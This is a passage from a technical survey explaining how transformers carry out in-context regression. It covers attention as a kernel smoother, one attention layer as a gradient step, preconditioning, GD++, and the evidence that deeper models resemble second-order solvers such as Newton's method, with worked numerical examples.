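The first of these models is the most informative about what training produces. Only one conjunction fits a teaching sequence, so a Bayes-optimal predictor for conjunctions would be perfect immediately after the sequence, regardless of how the examples were chosen. The model needed more examples, so although it is nearly perfect on random prompts, it does not track exactly which conjunctions remain possible.

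Bhattamishra and colleagues conclude from the mixture that one transformer can learn two algorithms and select the better one for each prompt. The accuracy curves fit this explanation, but they would look the same if the model had learned a single procedure that eliminates candidates more thoroughly. Distinguishing between these explanations would require evidence from inside the network.

### When attention becomes a neighbour rule

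When a softmax attention head acts as a kernel smoother, the scale of its scores sets the bandwidth. For inputs of length one and scores $\beta\, x_q^\top x_i$, the weights $a_1$ and $a_2$ on two examples have the ratio

$$\frac{a_1}{a_2} = \exp\left(\frac{\beta}{2}\big(\|x_q - x_2\|^2 - \|x_q - x_1\|^2\big)\right)$$

Suppose the squared distances are 0.5 and 0.6. With $\beta = 1$ the nearer example gets only 5% more weight than the other. With $\beta = 20$ it gets 2.7 times as much, and with $\beta = 200$ about 22,000 times as much. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the head copies the output of the nearest example.

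Li and colleagues' proof that training can drive a single layer to this limit also covers other test prompts, if the inputs lie on the sphere and the labels are bounded. The gap between the layer's predictions and the neighbour rule's shrinks as training continues, except on prompts where an example with a different label lies almost as close as the nearest one. Wu and Cao extend the training result to several neighbours for a layer that writes out intermediate steps. Both proofs use targets generated by a neighbour rule, so they show that training can produce the rule but not that it would do so on other tasks.

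For noisy values of a smooth function, copying one neighbour is usually a bad choice. Let the function change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and let the smoother average over a radius $h$. The examples inside that radius can be off by up to $Lh$, and their number grows in proportion to $nh^d$ for $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions. Up to constants, the squared error is then at most

$$L^2h^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{nh^d}$$

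which is smallest when $h$ is proportional to $(\sigma^2/(L^2 n))^{1/(d+2)}$. Steeper functions call for a narrower average and noisier outputs for a wider one.

Collins and colleagues studied this question in 2024 for a single softmax head. *Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises their account as one in which pretraining learns the bandwidth of a Gaussian smoother. The title of the 2024 paper says that attention adapts to the function's Lipschitz constant, $L$ in the formula above. On this account, the width of attention depends on the functions seen in training, though the prediction is still an average of the outputs shown in the prompt.

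### Attention with nothing to learn

Abedsoltan, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Scaling versus Task-Scaling in In-Context Learning*, asked how much of the attention mechanism has to be learned. They fixed the query, key and value matrices of a GPT-2-style model to the identity and replaced the softmax with a simpler normalisation, so that only the rest of the network, mainly its feed-forward layers, could adapt. After training on 2 million tasks, this simplified transformer performed about as well as a GPT-2-style model on decision trees, two-layer networks and sparse linear functions.

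They distinguish two ways in which a model can improve. Context scaling means the error falls as the prompt gets longer, with the number of training tasks fixed. Task scaling means the error falls as the number of training tasks grows, with the prompt length fixed. On linear regression, transformers showed both. An ordinary feed-forward network given the whole prompt as one long vector showed only task scaling.

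A single attention step is enough to produce context scaling. Abedsoltan and colleagues prove this with a kernel smoother called the Hilbert estimate, whose weights are

$$K(x_q, x_i) = \frac{1}{\|x_q - x_i\|^d}$$

It has no bandwidth to tune, yet it converges to the best possible prediction for very general functions as the number of examples grows. With features of this kind added to its input, the feed-forward network's error also fell as prompts got longer.

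As with other smoothers, convergence in the limit is little guide to accuracy on short prompts. In 20 dimensions, an example at distance 4.5 gets over 800 times the weight of one at the typical distance of 6.3, so the Hilbert estimate behaves much like copying one or a few neighbours. The strong results on trees must therefore come from the trained layers, which in a deep model transform the vectors between attention steps. The network thus still learns which inputs to treat as similar, even though the attention matrices are fixed.

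### From smoothing to kernel ridge regression

Kernel ridge regression uses the same similarities as a smoother but corrects for overlap between examples, much as least squares does. Suppose a one-dimensional prompt pairs input 0 with output 1 and input 2 with output 0, and the query is 1. A Gaussian smoother with bandwidth 1 predicts 0.5. If the first example appears twice, the smoother's prediction rises to 0.67. Kernel ridge regression with a negligible penalty predicts 0.53 in both cases, because the copy adds no information.

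Yan and colleagues prove that a transformer can carry out this correction. In their hand-built network, attention computes $D^{-1}\mathbf{K}$, the Gaussian kernel matrix with each row scaled to sum to one. The network then repeats the update

$$c_{t+1} = c_t + \eta D^{-1}\big(y - (\mathbf{K} + \lambda I)c_t\big)$$

whose fixed point is the exact solution. The feed-forward layers do the remaining arithmetic at each position. If the penalty grows in proportion to the prompt length, the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy. If the penalty stays fixed, the number of layers that the theorem needs also grows slightly faster than the prompt length. Like Bai and colleagues' constructions, this is only a proof that suitable weights exist.

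In separate experiments, they trained 12-layer GPT-2-style models from scratch on functions drawn from a Gaussian process with a Gaussian kernel. The inputs had 5 dimensions, and each prompt contained up to 40 slightly noisy examples. They then fitted a linear readout to each layer to see what that layer could predict. The error fell with depth and approached that of exact kernel ridge regression in the last layers. It came close after fewer layers for short prompts than for long ones.

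They also compared coefficients. For each prompt they collected a layer's predictions at 200 new queries and found the coefficients $c$ that best reproduced them. The direction of these coefficients moved closer to the exact solution from layer to layer. Three checks support the comparison:

- With an untrained network in place of the trained one, the similarity stayed near zero at every depth.
- With the kernel for random two-layer networks in place of the Gaussian one, the similarity was much lower and declined in the later layers.
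- When the test noise differed from the training noise, the errors fitted a solver with a fixed penalty that had stopped slightly early.

This is good evidence about what the trained models compute. Kernel ridge regression is Bayes-optimal on these tasks, so a model that nearly matches its error must also make nearly the same predictions. The evidence about how the models compute them is weaker. Yan and colleagues compared the layers with five iterative solvers, including gradient descent and the solver from their proof. The later layers resembled late steps of all five about equally well, since all five converge to the same answer. Yan and colleagues therefore do not claim that the trained models run the solver from their proof.

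### Functions known only to be smooth

All of these tasks come from a known distribution. Statisticians also study what a method can guarantee when it knows only how smooth the function is. For functions with smoothness $\alpha$ (roughly, the number of bounded derivatives) in $d$ dimensions, the lowest worst-case squared error that any method can guarantee shrinks in proportion to

$$n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$$

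This is the minimax rate. Halving the error takes just under three times as many examples in 3 dimensions with $\alpha = 3$, but about 2,000 times as many in 20 dimensions with $\alpha = 1$, so smoothness alone could not have helped much in Garg and colleagues' experiments.

*Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers* (Ching, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) proves that transformers can reach this rate for every $\alpha$. The network in the proof imitates a local polynomial estimator, which fits a polynomial to the examples near the query and gives closer examples more weight. A kernel smoother is the simplest case, where the polynomial is a constant. The first few layers compute the weights, further layers compute powers of the inputs, and the rest run gradient descent on the weighted fit. The number of parameters grows only with the logarithm of $n$.

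A second theorem shows that whichever transformer of this type has the lowest error on the training prompts achieves the minimax rate, if the number of training prompts is at least of order $n^{2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}\log^3 n$. This transformer need not resemble the hand-built one. The theorem does not show that gradient descent will find it, and Ching and colleagues leave that problem open.

Their simulation does use ordinary training. A 12-layer model with linear self-attention learned random smooth functions in 3 dimensions from prompts of 15 to 35 examples. Its error fell with prompt length about as fast as a local cubic estimator's and was lower throughout. As in the comparison with decision trees, the transformer had an advantage because it could learn the distribution of functions in training. A cubic in three variables also has 20 coefficients, too many for the shortest prompts to determine,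 and Ching and colleagues had to add a ridge penalty to improve the baseline.

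## Does one attention layer perform a step of gradient descent?

A single layer of linear self-attention, trained on linear regression, learns to perform one step of gradient descent. Linear self-attention omits the softmax and weights values by plain inner products. The layer is simple enough that researchers can compare its trained weights with weights written by hand to perform that step, so the evidence covers how the layer computes its predictions as well as the predictions themselves. But the layer can compute little else, and one step of gradient descent is much less accurate than least squares.

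### A gradient step written as attention

The construction comes from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. Each example is a single token $e_i = (x_i, y_i)$ that holds both input and output, and the query token is $(x_q, 0)$. The layer adds to each token $e_j$ the vector

$$P\sum_{i=1}^{k} (W_V e_i)\,(W_K e_i)^\top (W_Q e_j)$$

where the sum runs over the examples and leaves out the query. For gradient descent that starts from zero, the matrices are:

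- $W_K$ and $W_Q$ keep a token's input and erase its output, so the score between two tokens is $x_i^\top x_j$.
- $W_V$ erases the input and reverses the sign of the output, so the value is $-y_i$.
- $P$ multiplies the result by $\eta/k$.

The inputs stay as they are, and each output slot changes by

$$y_j \leftarrow y_j - \frac{\eta}{k}\sum_{i} y_i\, x_i^\top x_j$$

One gradient step from zero weights gives $w_1 = \frac{\eta}{k}\sum_i y_i x_i$, so the layer subtracts exactly $w_1^\top x_j$. The query's slot starts at 0 and ends at $-w_1^\top x_q$, and negating this value gives the prediction.

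In the two-example prompt used earlier, the tokens are $(1,0,2)$, $(1,1,1)$ and $(-1,2,0)$. The query's scores with the examples are $-1$ and $1$, and the values are $-2$ and $-1$, so the weighted sum is $2 - 1 = 1$. With $\eta = 1$, multiplying by $\eta/k = 0.5$ and reversing the sign gives $-0.5$, the same prediction as before. The layer also changes the two example outputs from 2 and 1 to 0.5 and $-1$, the residuals after the first step. A second copy of the layer would use them to take the second step and predict $-1.25$.

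### Comparing the trained layer with the constructed one

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a layer of this type on noiseless prompts with 10 examples in 10 dimensions, with inputs drawn uniformly between $-1$ and 1. They compared it with the constructed layer, whose step size they tuned on 10,000 tasks. On 10,000 new tasks, the two layers' predictions agreed almost perfectly, as did the direction and length of the predictions' gradients with respect to the query.

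They also compared the trained weights with the constructed ones. Multiplying one pair of matrices by a constant and dividing the other pair by it leaves the layer's output unchanged, so they first corrected for this. The two sets of matrices then looked the same, and a layer that used their average had the same loss as either. The match fails when training reuses a fixed set of 128 tasks, but is almost perfect with 8,192.

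On inputs outside the training range, the trained layer's loss rises along with that of gradient descent. The best step size for inputs between $-1$ and 1 is too large for wider inputs. By a calculation like the earlier ones for Gaussian inputs, a single step of this size has an expected normalised error of about 0.5 in the training range, 1.3 when the inputs are 1.5 times as large, and 5 when they are twice as large. The shared rise in loss is good evidence that the trained layer performs a gradient step, because the scale of the inputs doesn't affect least squares. A similar test with larger task weights is less informative, since any method whose prediction is proportional to the outputs would pass it.

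### How much the architecture decides

Mahankali and colleagues prove that this layer minimises its training loss by performing one gradient step when the inputs and task weights are standard Gaussian. They rewrite the loss as a constant plus the average squared distance between the layer's implied weights and the ridge regression estimate. Training therefore moves the implied weights closer to that estimate, but the layer can't match it, because ridge regression requires a matrix inverse and the layer computes only sums of simple products.

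A short calculation shows how few options remain. The prediction of any such layer has the form

$$\hat y = \sum_i (a^\top x_i + b\,y_i)\,(x_i^\top A\, x_q + y_i\, c^\top x_q)$$

for some number $b$, vectors $a$ and $c$, and matrix $A$. If every output in the prompt changes sign, the correct answer does too. The products with no $y_i$ or with $y_i^2$ keep their sign, so they can only add error when $w$ and $-w$ are equally likely. The other two products combine into

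$$\sum_i y_i\, x_i^\top (bA + a c^\top)\, x_q$$

This is one gradient step from zero with a matrix in place of the step size. Training only has to find the matrix. Standard Gaussian inputs have the same distribution in every direction, so the best matrix is a multiple of the identity, which acts as an ordinary step size.

The layer's behaviour on nonlinear tasks supports this reading. Mahankali and colleagues prove that the best layer still takes a gradient step for linear regression when a random neural network generates the outputs. They attribute this to the layer's architecture, which cannot use more complex structure in the outputs. Garg and colleagues' twelve-layer model, by contrast, captured some of the curvature of such functions.

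The result is also weak evidence against the lookup account. Like the averaging estimator, the layer can give an example a negative weight but doesn't adjust that weight for the other examples. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that a single step is equivalent to kernel smoothing, in a loose sense that allows negative weights, but argue that this description is too limited for deeper models.

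### Preconditioning

A single step size works badly when some input coordinates vary much more than others. Suppose the first coordinate has variance 4, the second has variance 0.25, and the true weights are $(1, 1)$. In a long prompt, the average of $y_i x_i$ is then close to $(4, 0.25)$. A step size of 0.25 gives the weights $(1, 0.06)$ and a step size of 4 gives $(16, 1)$, so no single step size gets both weights right.

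Preconditioned gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a matrix, which can stretch some directions and shrink others. Here the matrix would multiply the first coordinate by 0.25 and the second by 4, which gives $(1, 1)$. In general, the ideal matrix for long prompts is the inverse of the input covariance $\Lambda$.

Mahankali and colleagues prove that the best layer takes a preconditioned step when the inputs have unequal variances and the task weights vary in inverse proportion. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, prove a similar result for standard Gaussian weights. For noiseless training prompts with $N$ examples, the best matrix is $\Gamma^{-1}$, where

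$$\Gamma = \Big(1 + \frac{1}{N}\Big)\Lambda + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)}{N}\, I$$

and $\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)$ is the sum of the variances. As $N$ grows, $\Gamma$ approaches $\Lambda$. With few examples, the last term acts like a ridge penalty. For $N = 10$ in the example above, the factors are about 0.21 and 1.4 instead of 0.25 and 4. The large coordinate's contribution to the outputs acts as noise when the layer estimates the small coordinate's weight, and a factor of 4 would amplify that noise too much.

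These theorems identify the best weights but don't show that training finds them. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, close this gap for gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps and unlimited training prompts. From a suitably structured, small starting point, the layer converges to the global minimum. On a test prompt with $k$ examples it then predicts

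$$\hat y = x_q^\top\, \Gamma^{-1}\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i y_i x_i\Big)$$

For standard inputs, $\Gamma^{-1}$ equals the best step size derived earlier, $N/(N+d+1)$. When training and test prompts are equally long, the layer therefore has the same expected error as one gradient descent step of that size. With 20 examples in 20 dimensions, that error is 0.51, compared with 0.02 for Garg and colleagues' twelve-layer model and zero for least squares.

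Longer test prompts alone don't remove the error, because the layer keeps the smaller step size it learned from short training prompts. By Zhang and colleagues' formula, a layer trained on 20-example prompts still has an error of 0.26 as test prompts become infinitely long.

The layer falls short of least squares because $\Gamma$ is fixed after training, which also makes the layer sensitive to changes in the input covariance. Least squares uses the inputs in each prompt instead. In the two-example prompt, $\sum_i y_i x_i$ is $(3, 1)$, and multiplying it by the prompt's own inverse gives

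$$(X^\top X)^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

One step with this matrix recovers the true weights exactly.

### GD++: transforming the inputs as well

A linear attention layer can't compute that inverse, but it can use the prompt's inputs to make the next step more effective. Von Oswald and colleagues found that trained models with several linear layers outperform the same number of plain gradient steps. A variant that they call GD++ describes these models much better. Along with the usual step, it changes every input, including the query:

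$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma X^\top X)\,x_j$$

A single head can make both changes if its value matrix also passes on the inputs and $P$ multiplies them by $-\gamma$. In a one-layer model, the new inputs don't affect the prediction, because it comes from the output slot.

The transformation turns each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $X^\top X$ into $\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$. The largest eigenvalue limits the step size, and progress is slowest in the direction of the smallest, so gradient descent converges faster when the ratio between them is smaller. In the two-example prompt, the eigenvalues are 2.62 and 0.38. With $\gamma = 0.2$ they become 0.59 and 0.33, which reduces their ratio from 6.9 to 1.8.

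The next layer can then take a larger step. With $\eta/k = 2$, it moves the prediction from $-0.5$ to $-2.82$, whereas two plain steps of the original size give $-1.25$. On the original inputs, repeated steps diverge once $\eta/k$ exceeds about 0.76.

Tuning $\gamma$ and the step size was enough to match almost perfectly the predictions of a model that applies one trained layer twice. Ahn and colleagues prove that, for inputs with equal variance in all directions, GD++ corresponds to a critical point of the training loss, where the gradient is zero. This is weaker than their single-layer result, since a critical point need not be the minimum.

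### What changes with softmax attention

A single head of ordinary softmax attention does worse than a gradient step, but von Oswald and colleagues found that a second head greatly reduces the gap. When the scores are small, the softmax weights are close to equal, and their differences are proportional to the scores. One head therefore returns roughly the average output plus a small gradient step. A second head with scores of the opposite sign returns the same average minus that step, so subtracting one from the other removes the average.

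In the two-example prompt, a head that multiplies the scores $-1$ and $1$ by 0.1 returns 1.450, and a head that multiplies them by $-0.1$ returns 1.550. Subtracting the second output from the first and multiplying by five gives $-0.498$, almost exactly the gradient step's $-0.5$.

He, Pan and colleagues (*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, 2025) found that training produces this arrangement from random starting weights. The heads divide into a positive and a negative group with scores of nearly equal size, and their value weights sum to about zero. Together they approximate a gradient step on inputs with the prompt average subtracted, which the paper calls debiased gradient descent. A single softmax head instead learns a kernel smoother and has a higher error.

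With very long prompts, even one softmax head is enough to perform a gradient step. Boursier and Boyer (2025), in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, use the fact that softmax attention over infinitely many Gaussian tokens is linear, because exponential weights shift a Gaussian's centre in proportion to the score's direction without changing its shape. This lets them extend Zhang and colleagues' training results to softmax layers with sufficiently long prompts. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) proves that, in the limit, a single head performs one gradient step on the expected loss, up to scale. In this limit, a head can be both a kernel smoother and a gradient step.

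The required prompt length depends on the scale of the attention scores. By a standard approximation, unequal weights typically reduce the effective number of examples by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 500 million, when the scores are plain inner products in 20 dimensions. At the $1/\sqrt{d}$ scale that He et al. report for a single head, the factor is only about 2.7.

In the 2026 comparison by Goel and colleagues, one-layer models had about twice the error of the best gradient step, which seems at first to contradict these single-layer results. Goel and colleagues attribute the high errors to one layer being able to take only one step, but a good single step would have had a much lower error.

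The prompt format is a more likely cause. If inputs and outputs occupy separate tokens, as in Garg and colleagues' design, a single layer cannot multiply $x_i$ by $y_i$. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer model on separate tokens, it matched one gradient step, not two. Its first layer became sensitive to the neighbouring token just before the loss dropped, which suggests it was copying each output next to its input. The model trained successfully only when the first layer used softmax.

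### Logistic regression

For classification, the softmax can be exactly the right operation. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, use labels $y_i = \pm 1$ and a weight vector $\theta$ whose sign on an input gives the predicted class. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i e^{-y_i \theta^\top x_i}$$

(Logistic regression normally uses a slightly different loss.) Dividing the negative gradient by the loss gives

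$$-\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{L(\theta)} = \sum_i \frac{e^{-y_i \theta^\top x_i}}{\sum_l e^{-y_l \theta^\top x_l}}\; y_i x_i$$

The right-hand side is a softmax-weighted average of the vectors $y_i x_i$, with the most weight on the examples that $\theta$ classifies worst. If the tokens hold these vectors and another token holds $\theta$, a single head performs this step exactly, which is called normalised gradient descent. The model outputs the updated $\theta$ instead of a label for a query.

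Zhang and Cao then train one layer to imitate ordinary gradient descent, which doesn't divide by the loss. They prove that the layer instead converges to normalised gradient descent, and suggest that transformers may learn algorithms different from the one they are trained to imitate.

The training set-up weakens this conclusion. The softmax always divides by a sum, so the architecture again favours normalised steps. The two algorithms are also nearly the same on the training prompts. Each prompt has many examples and starts from a random $\theta$ of length one, so in high dimensions the loss is always close to $e^{\sigma^2/2}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the inputs. Dividing by a nearly constant loss only rescales the step, and the trained layer compensates by multiplying the teacher's step size by about $e^{\sigma^2/2}$. The algorithms differ much only once $\theta$ fits the examples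 well, because ordinary gradient steps, unlike normalised ones, then shrink with the loss.

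## Which algorithm do deeper transformers run?

Deeper transformers refine their predictions from layer to layer much faster than plain gradient descent would. Several fast solvers fit the evidence about equally well, and in very small models the method seems to differ between training runs.

On a noiseless prompt, a long run of gradient descent, Newton's method (explained below) and the closed-form solution $X^{+}y$ all end at the minimum-norm least-squares prediction, which is $-4$ on the two-example prompt used earlier. A transformer whose final prediction matches least squares therefore matches all three, so that prediction can't show which algorithm it runs. The three differ only in how they reach the prediction, so the evidence has to come from models too shallow to reach it, from the intermediate layers of deep models, or from the models' internal states.

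### Models with few layers

Akyürek and colleagues trained models of different depths on noiseless data and compared them with the textbook methods on prompts with fewer examples than dimensions. A one-layer model is closest to a single gradient step, though the fit is poor. Models with two to four layers are closest to ridge regression, and models with eight or more layers match least squares.

The ridge phase is surprising because, when the outputs contain no noise, a penalty only makes predictions worse. But an iterative solver stopped before it converges would give similar predictions. On the two-example prompt, four steps of gradient descent and ridge regression with a penalty of 0.29 both predict $-2.19$. The comparison included only very short runs of gradient descent, so a model that took several steps could have been mistaken for ridge regression.

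### Two constructions and a probe

Akyürek and colleagues also prove that a transformer can carry out two regression algorithms. They build both algorithms from simple operations that each take one layer, such as copying numbers between positions or multiplying them.

The first construction performs a gradient step on one example. It copies the input next to its output, computes the residual $w^\top x_i - y_i$, multiplies it by $x_i$ and subtracts a multiple of the result from $w$. The length of the internal vectors only needs to be proportional to $d$, but each update is a chain of nine operations, so it takes nine layers.

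The other construction updates a matrix inverse when an example arrives. It uses the Sherman-Morrison formula, which for a symmetric matrix $A$ is

$$(A + x x^\top)^{-1} = A^{-1} - \frac{A^{-1}x\,x^\top A^{-1}}{1 + x^\top A^{-1}x}$$

For ridge regression with $\lambda = 1$ on the two-example prompt, $A$ starts as the identity. Adding the input $(1,0)$ changes the inverse to a diagonal matrix with entries 0.5 and 1. Adding $(1,1)$ gives

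$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & -0.2 \\ -0.2 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

and multiplying this by $X^\top y = (3,1)$ gives the ridge weights $(1,0)$. The answer is exact after one pass, but the depth grows with the number of examples, and each internal vector must have room for about $d^2$ numbers.

Neither construction describes the trained models. An eight-layer model matches least squares, but the first construction needs more than eight layers for a single update. In 16 dimensions, a model with internal vectors of length 32 can make predictions close to those of ridge regression, whereas the second construction has to store a $16 \times 16$ matrix, which has 256 entries.

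Akyürek and colleagues used probes to see what a trained model computes. A probe is a small network trained to recover some quantity from the hidden states of a model whose weights stay frozen. On 4-dimensional problems, the probes could recover the vector $X^\top y$ from about layer 7 and the least-squares weights from about layer 12. A probe with a hidden layer recovered both more accurately than a linear probe, which suggests that the model encodes them non-linearly, unlike the constructions.

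A successful probe shows that a layer contains enough information to work out a quantity, but not that the model uses that quantity. A non-linear probe may also do part of the calculation itself. To guard against this, Akyürek and colleagues trained a control model on a single fixed weight vector, so it didn't need to learn from the prompt. Probes recovered $X^\top y$ much less accurately from the control than from the in-context learner.

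The order of the two quantities doesn't identify the algorithm either, because gradient descent from zero, Newton's method and the closed form can all begin with $X^\top y$ and all end with the least-squares weights. An intervention would be stronger evidence. If an experimenter replaced the encoded weights with those from another prompt and the prediction changed to match, the model would have to be using the encoded weights. Chen and colleagues did intervene, but they removed whole attention heads rather than changing a particular encoded quantity.

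### Newton's method

Newton's method, in the form relevant here, improves an estimate $M$ of the inverse of $S = X^\top X$:

$$M_{n+1} = 2M_n - M_n S M_n, \qquad \hat w_n = M_n X^\top y$$

If $M_n$ were the exact inverse, $I - M_nS$ would be zero. Substituting the update gives

$$I - M_{n+1}S = (I - M_nS)^2$$

so each iteration squares the remaining error. Gradient descent only multiplies it by the same factor $I - \frac{\eta}{k}S$ at every step. If Newton's method starts from $M_0 = \frac{\eta}{k}I$, its first estimate is one gradient step, and after $n$ iterations it has reached exactly the same weights as $2^n$ gradient steps.

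On the two-example prompt with $\eta/k = 0.5$, each gradient-descent step leaves $1 - 0.5 \times 0.38 \approx 0.809$ of the error in the direction of the smaller eigenvalue, 0.38. Five Newton iterations leave $0.809^{32}$, or about 0.001, of the initial error in that direction.

| Newton iterations | Equivalent gradient steps | Error left in the slow direction | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.809 | −0.50 |
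| 1 | 2 | 0.655 | −1.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.428 | −2.19 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.184 | −3.22 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.034 | −3.86 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.001 | −4.00 |

The difference grows when some directions are much slower than others. Let $\kappa$ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of $S$. To reach an error of $\epsilon$, gradient descent needs on the order of $\kappa \log(1/\epsilon)$ steps, while Newton's method needs on the order of $\log\kappa + \log\log(1/\epsilon)$. Methods like Newton's are called second-order because they use the curvature of the squared error, here the matrix $S$, to correct the gradient.

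### Matching layers with iterations

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, compared the two rates with the layers of a trained model. They used Garg and colleagues' 12-layer model and training procedure. They then froze the network and trained a new linear readout for each layer to predict the output from that layer's vectors, giving twelve successive predictions for every prompt.

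They then computed each layer's errors at all prompt lengths and used cosine similarity to compare them with a solver's errors. For each layer, they recorded the number of solver steps that gave the highest similarity. Besides Newton's method and gradient descent, they tested conjugate gradient, a faster relative of gradient descent that chooses each direction to avoid undoing earlier progress. The table gives the best-matching number of steps for four layers, with the similarity in brackets.

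| Layer | Newton | Conjugate gradient | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 (0.929) | 1 (0.937) | 1 (0.870) |
| 5 | 8 (0.927) | 4 (0.930) | 50 (0.905) |
| 7 | 14 (0.980) | about 15 (0.982) | about 200 (0.974) |
| 9 | 20 (0.993) | about 40 (0.994) | about 900 (0.986) |

With each layer, the number of Newton iterations rises by about three, while the number of gradient steps roughly doubles. Little changes after layer 9, because the predictions have almost converged. Fu and colleagues conclude that transformers converge at about the same rate as Newton's method and exponentially faster than gradient descent.

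The best match at layer 9 is about 900 gradient steps, whereas 20 Newton iterations would equal about a million if they started from a multiple of the identity. The number is smaller because Fu and colleagues start from a multiple of $S$. Let $r$ be a direction's eigenvalue divided by the largest one. The error left in that direction is about $(1 - r^2)^{2^n}$ after $n$ Newton iterations and $(1 - r)^t$ after $t$ gradient steps. The Newton error becomes small once $r$ is above roughly $2^{-n/2}$, and the gradient-descent error once $r$ is above roughly $1/t$, so $n$ iterations get about as far as $2^{n/2}$ gradient steps. For $n = 14$ and 20, this estimate gives 128 and 1,024 steps, close to the measured 200 and 900.

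The table is strong evidence against plain gradient descent, since a single late layer would have to perform hundreds of steps. It is weaker evidence for Newton's method. Conjugate gradient matches all four layers slightly better, and its only disadvantage is that the number of steps it needs also grows roughly exponentially with depth. That growth counts against conjugate gradient if every layer does about the same amount of work, but the layers have separate weights, so they may not. BFGS, which builds up an estimate of the inverse from successive gradients, also matches the later layers with a steady number of steps per layer. Fu and colleagues therefore claim only that transformers approximate some second-order method.

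Their test with unequal input variances is more direct. They trained on inputs with a variance of 100 in half of the directions and 1 in the others, and randomly rotated these directions for each prompt. The transformer's performance matched about 21 Newton iterations, as it had with equal variances, whereas gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps. A fixed preconditioner, like the one a single attention layer learns, would not help because the directions in which gradient descent is slow change with each prompt. The model must therefore adapt its correction to the inputs.

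The last layer also behaves like a solver that stops slightly early. On prompts with about 20 examples, it agrees less closely with least squares but still matches the best-fitting iteration of Newton's method equally well. When there are as many examples as dimensions, $S$ usually has a very small eigenvalue, and an iterative method fits the corresponding direction last. By a rough calculation, 21 Newton iterations would leave a normalised error of about 0.03 at 20 examples, comparable to the 0.02 that Garg and colleagues measured. At 40 examples, Newton's method would have practically converged, so the transformer's remaining error of 0.0006 needs another explanation, such as imprecise arithmetic.

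Fu and colleagues also prove that a transformer with $n + 8$ layers can perform $n$ Newton iterations. Three layers set up $M_0$, each iteration takes one layer, and five layers form the prediction. Every input token stores $M_n x_i$ next to $x_i$, so the internal vectors need a length proportional only to $d$. Trained models need vectors of about this length. With 20-dimensional inputs, they match least squares when the vectors have length 32 or 64, but not when they are shorter.

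The trained network can't be using this construction, though. With twelve layers, the construction could run only four iterations, far fewer than the 20 or so that match the trained model. In the constructed network's middle layers, the vectors at the input tokens also contain no information about the outputs, so a linear readout there could not predict anything useful, but readouts in the trained model improve steadily from the third layer.

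*How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024) tests for the same pattern in logistic regression by comparing trained transformers of 1 to 40 layers with steps of Newton's method. It also describes a different way to invert the matrix, from later work by von Oswald and colleagues. This approach needs less memory than Newton's method but reduces the error only by a constant factor per step, so with one step per layer it would be too slow to explain Fu and colleagues' results.

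### A gradient method that is just as fast

*Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues, 2024) offers another explanation for the fast convergence. It proves that GD++, the variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs, can solve least squares in on the order of $\log\kappa + \log\log(1/\epsilon)$ layers, the same rate as Newton's method.

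The speed comes from the transformation, which turns each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $S$ into $\lambda(1 - \gamma\lambda)^2$. One option is to set $\gamma = 1/(3\lambda_{\max})$ in every layer, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue at that layer. This shrinks the largest eigenvalue to $4/9$ of its size and hardly changes much smaller ones. On the two-example prompt, the ratio between the two eigenvalues falls from 6.9 to 3.4, 1.8, 1.2, 1.03 and 1.0005 over five layers.

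At first, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue roughly halves with each layer. Once the eigenvalues are close together, each layer approximately squares their relative difference, because the curve $\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$ is flat at the largest eigenvalue. A 10% difference becomes about 0.75% and then about 0.004%. When the eigenvalues are nearly equal, one gradient step of the right size removes almost all of the remaining error.

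Fu and colleagues cite lower bounds showing that gradient-based methods can't converge this quickly, but those bounds apply to methods that use the original inputs at every step. After $t$ ordinary gradient steps, the estimate contains powers of $S$ only up to order $t$, whereas Newton's method can double the highest power with each iteration. A linear attention layer multiplies the contents of three tokens, so each layer in a stack can triple the highest power. Many well-trained stacks of attention layers could therefore converge rapidly, so rapid convergence isn't distinctive of Newton's method.

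In a footnote added after the first version of their paper, Fu and colleagues say that this result supports their claim, because GD++ approximates the inverse implicitly. So the disagreement is partly about terminology, but the two accounts also differ in what the network stores. GD++ keeps a running prediction in the query's output slot, so a readout could recover a better answer from each successive layer, as it does in the trained model. However, the theorem is about linear attention, while the trained model uses softmax attention and feed-forward networks.

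Vladymyrov and colleagues also show that, at every layer of a linear-attention model, the query's output slot contains $-w^\top x_q$ for some weight vector $w$, which can depend on the examples in a complicated way. The model's predictions must therefore be linear in the query, whatever its training tasks were. Finding linear predictions is more informative in a softmax model, which has no such restriction.

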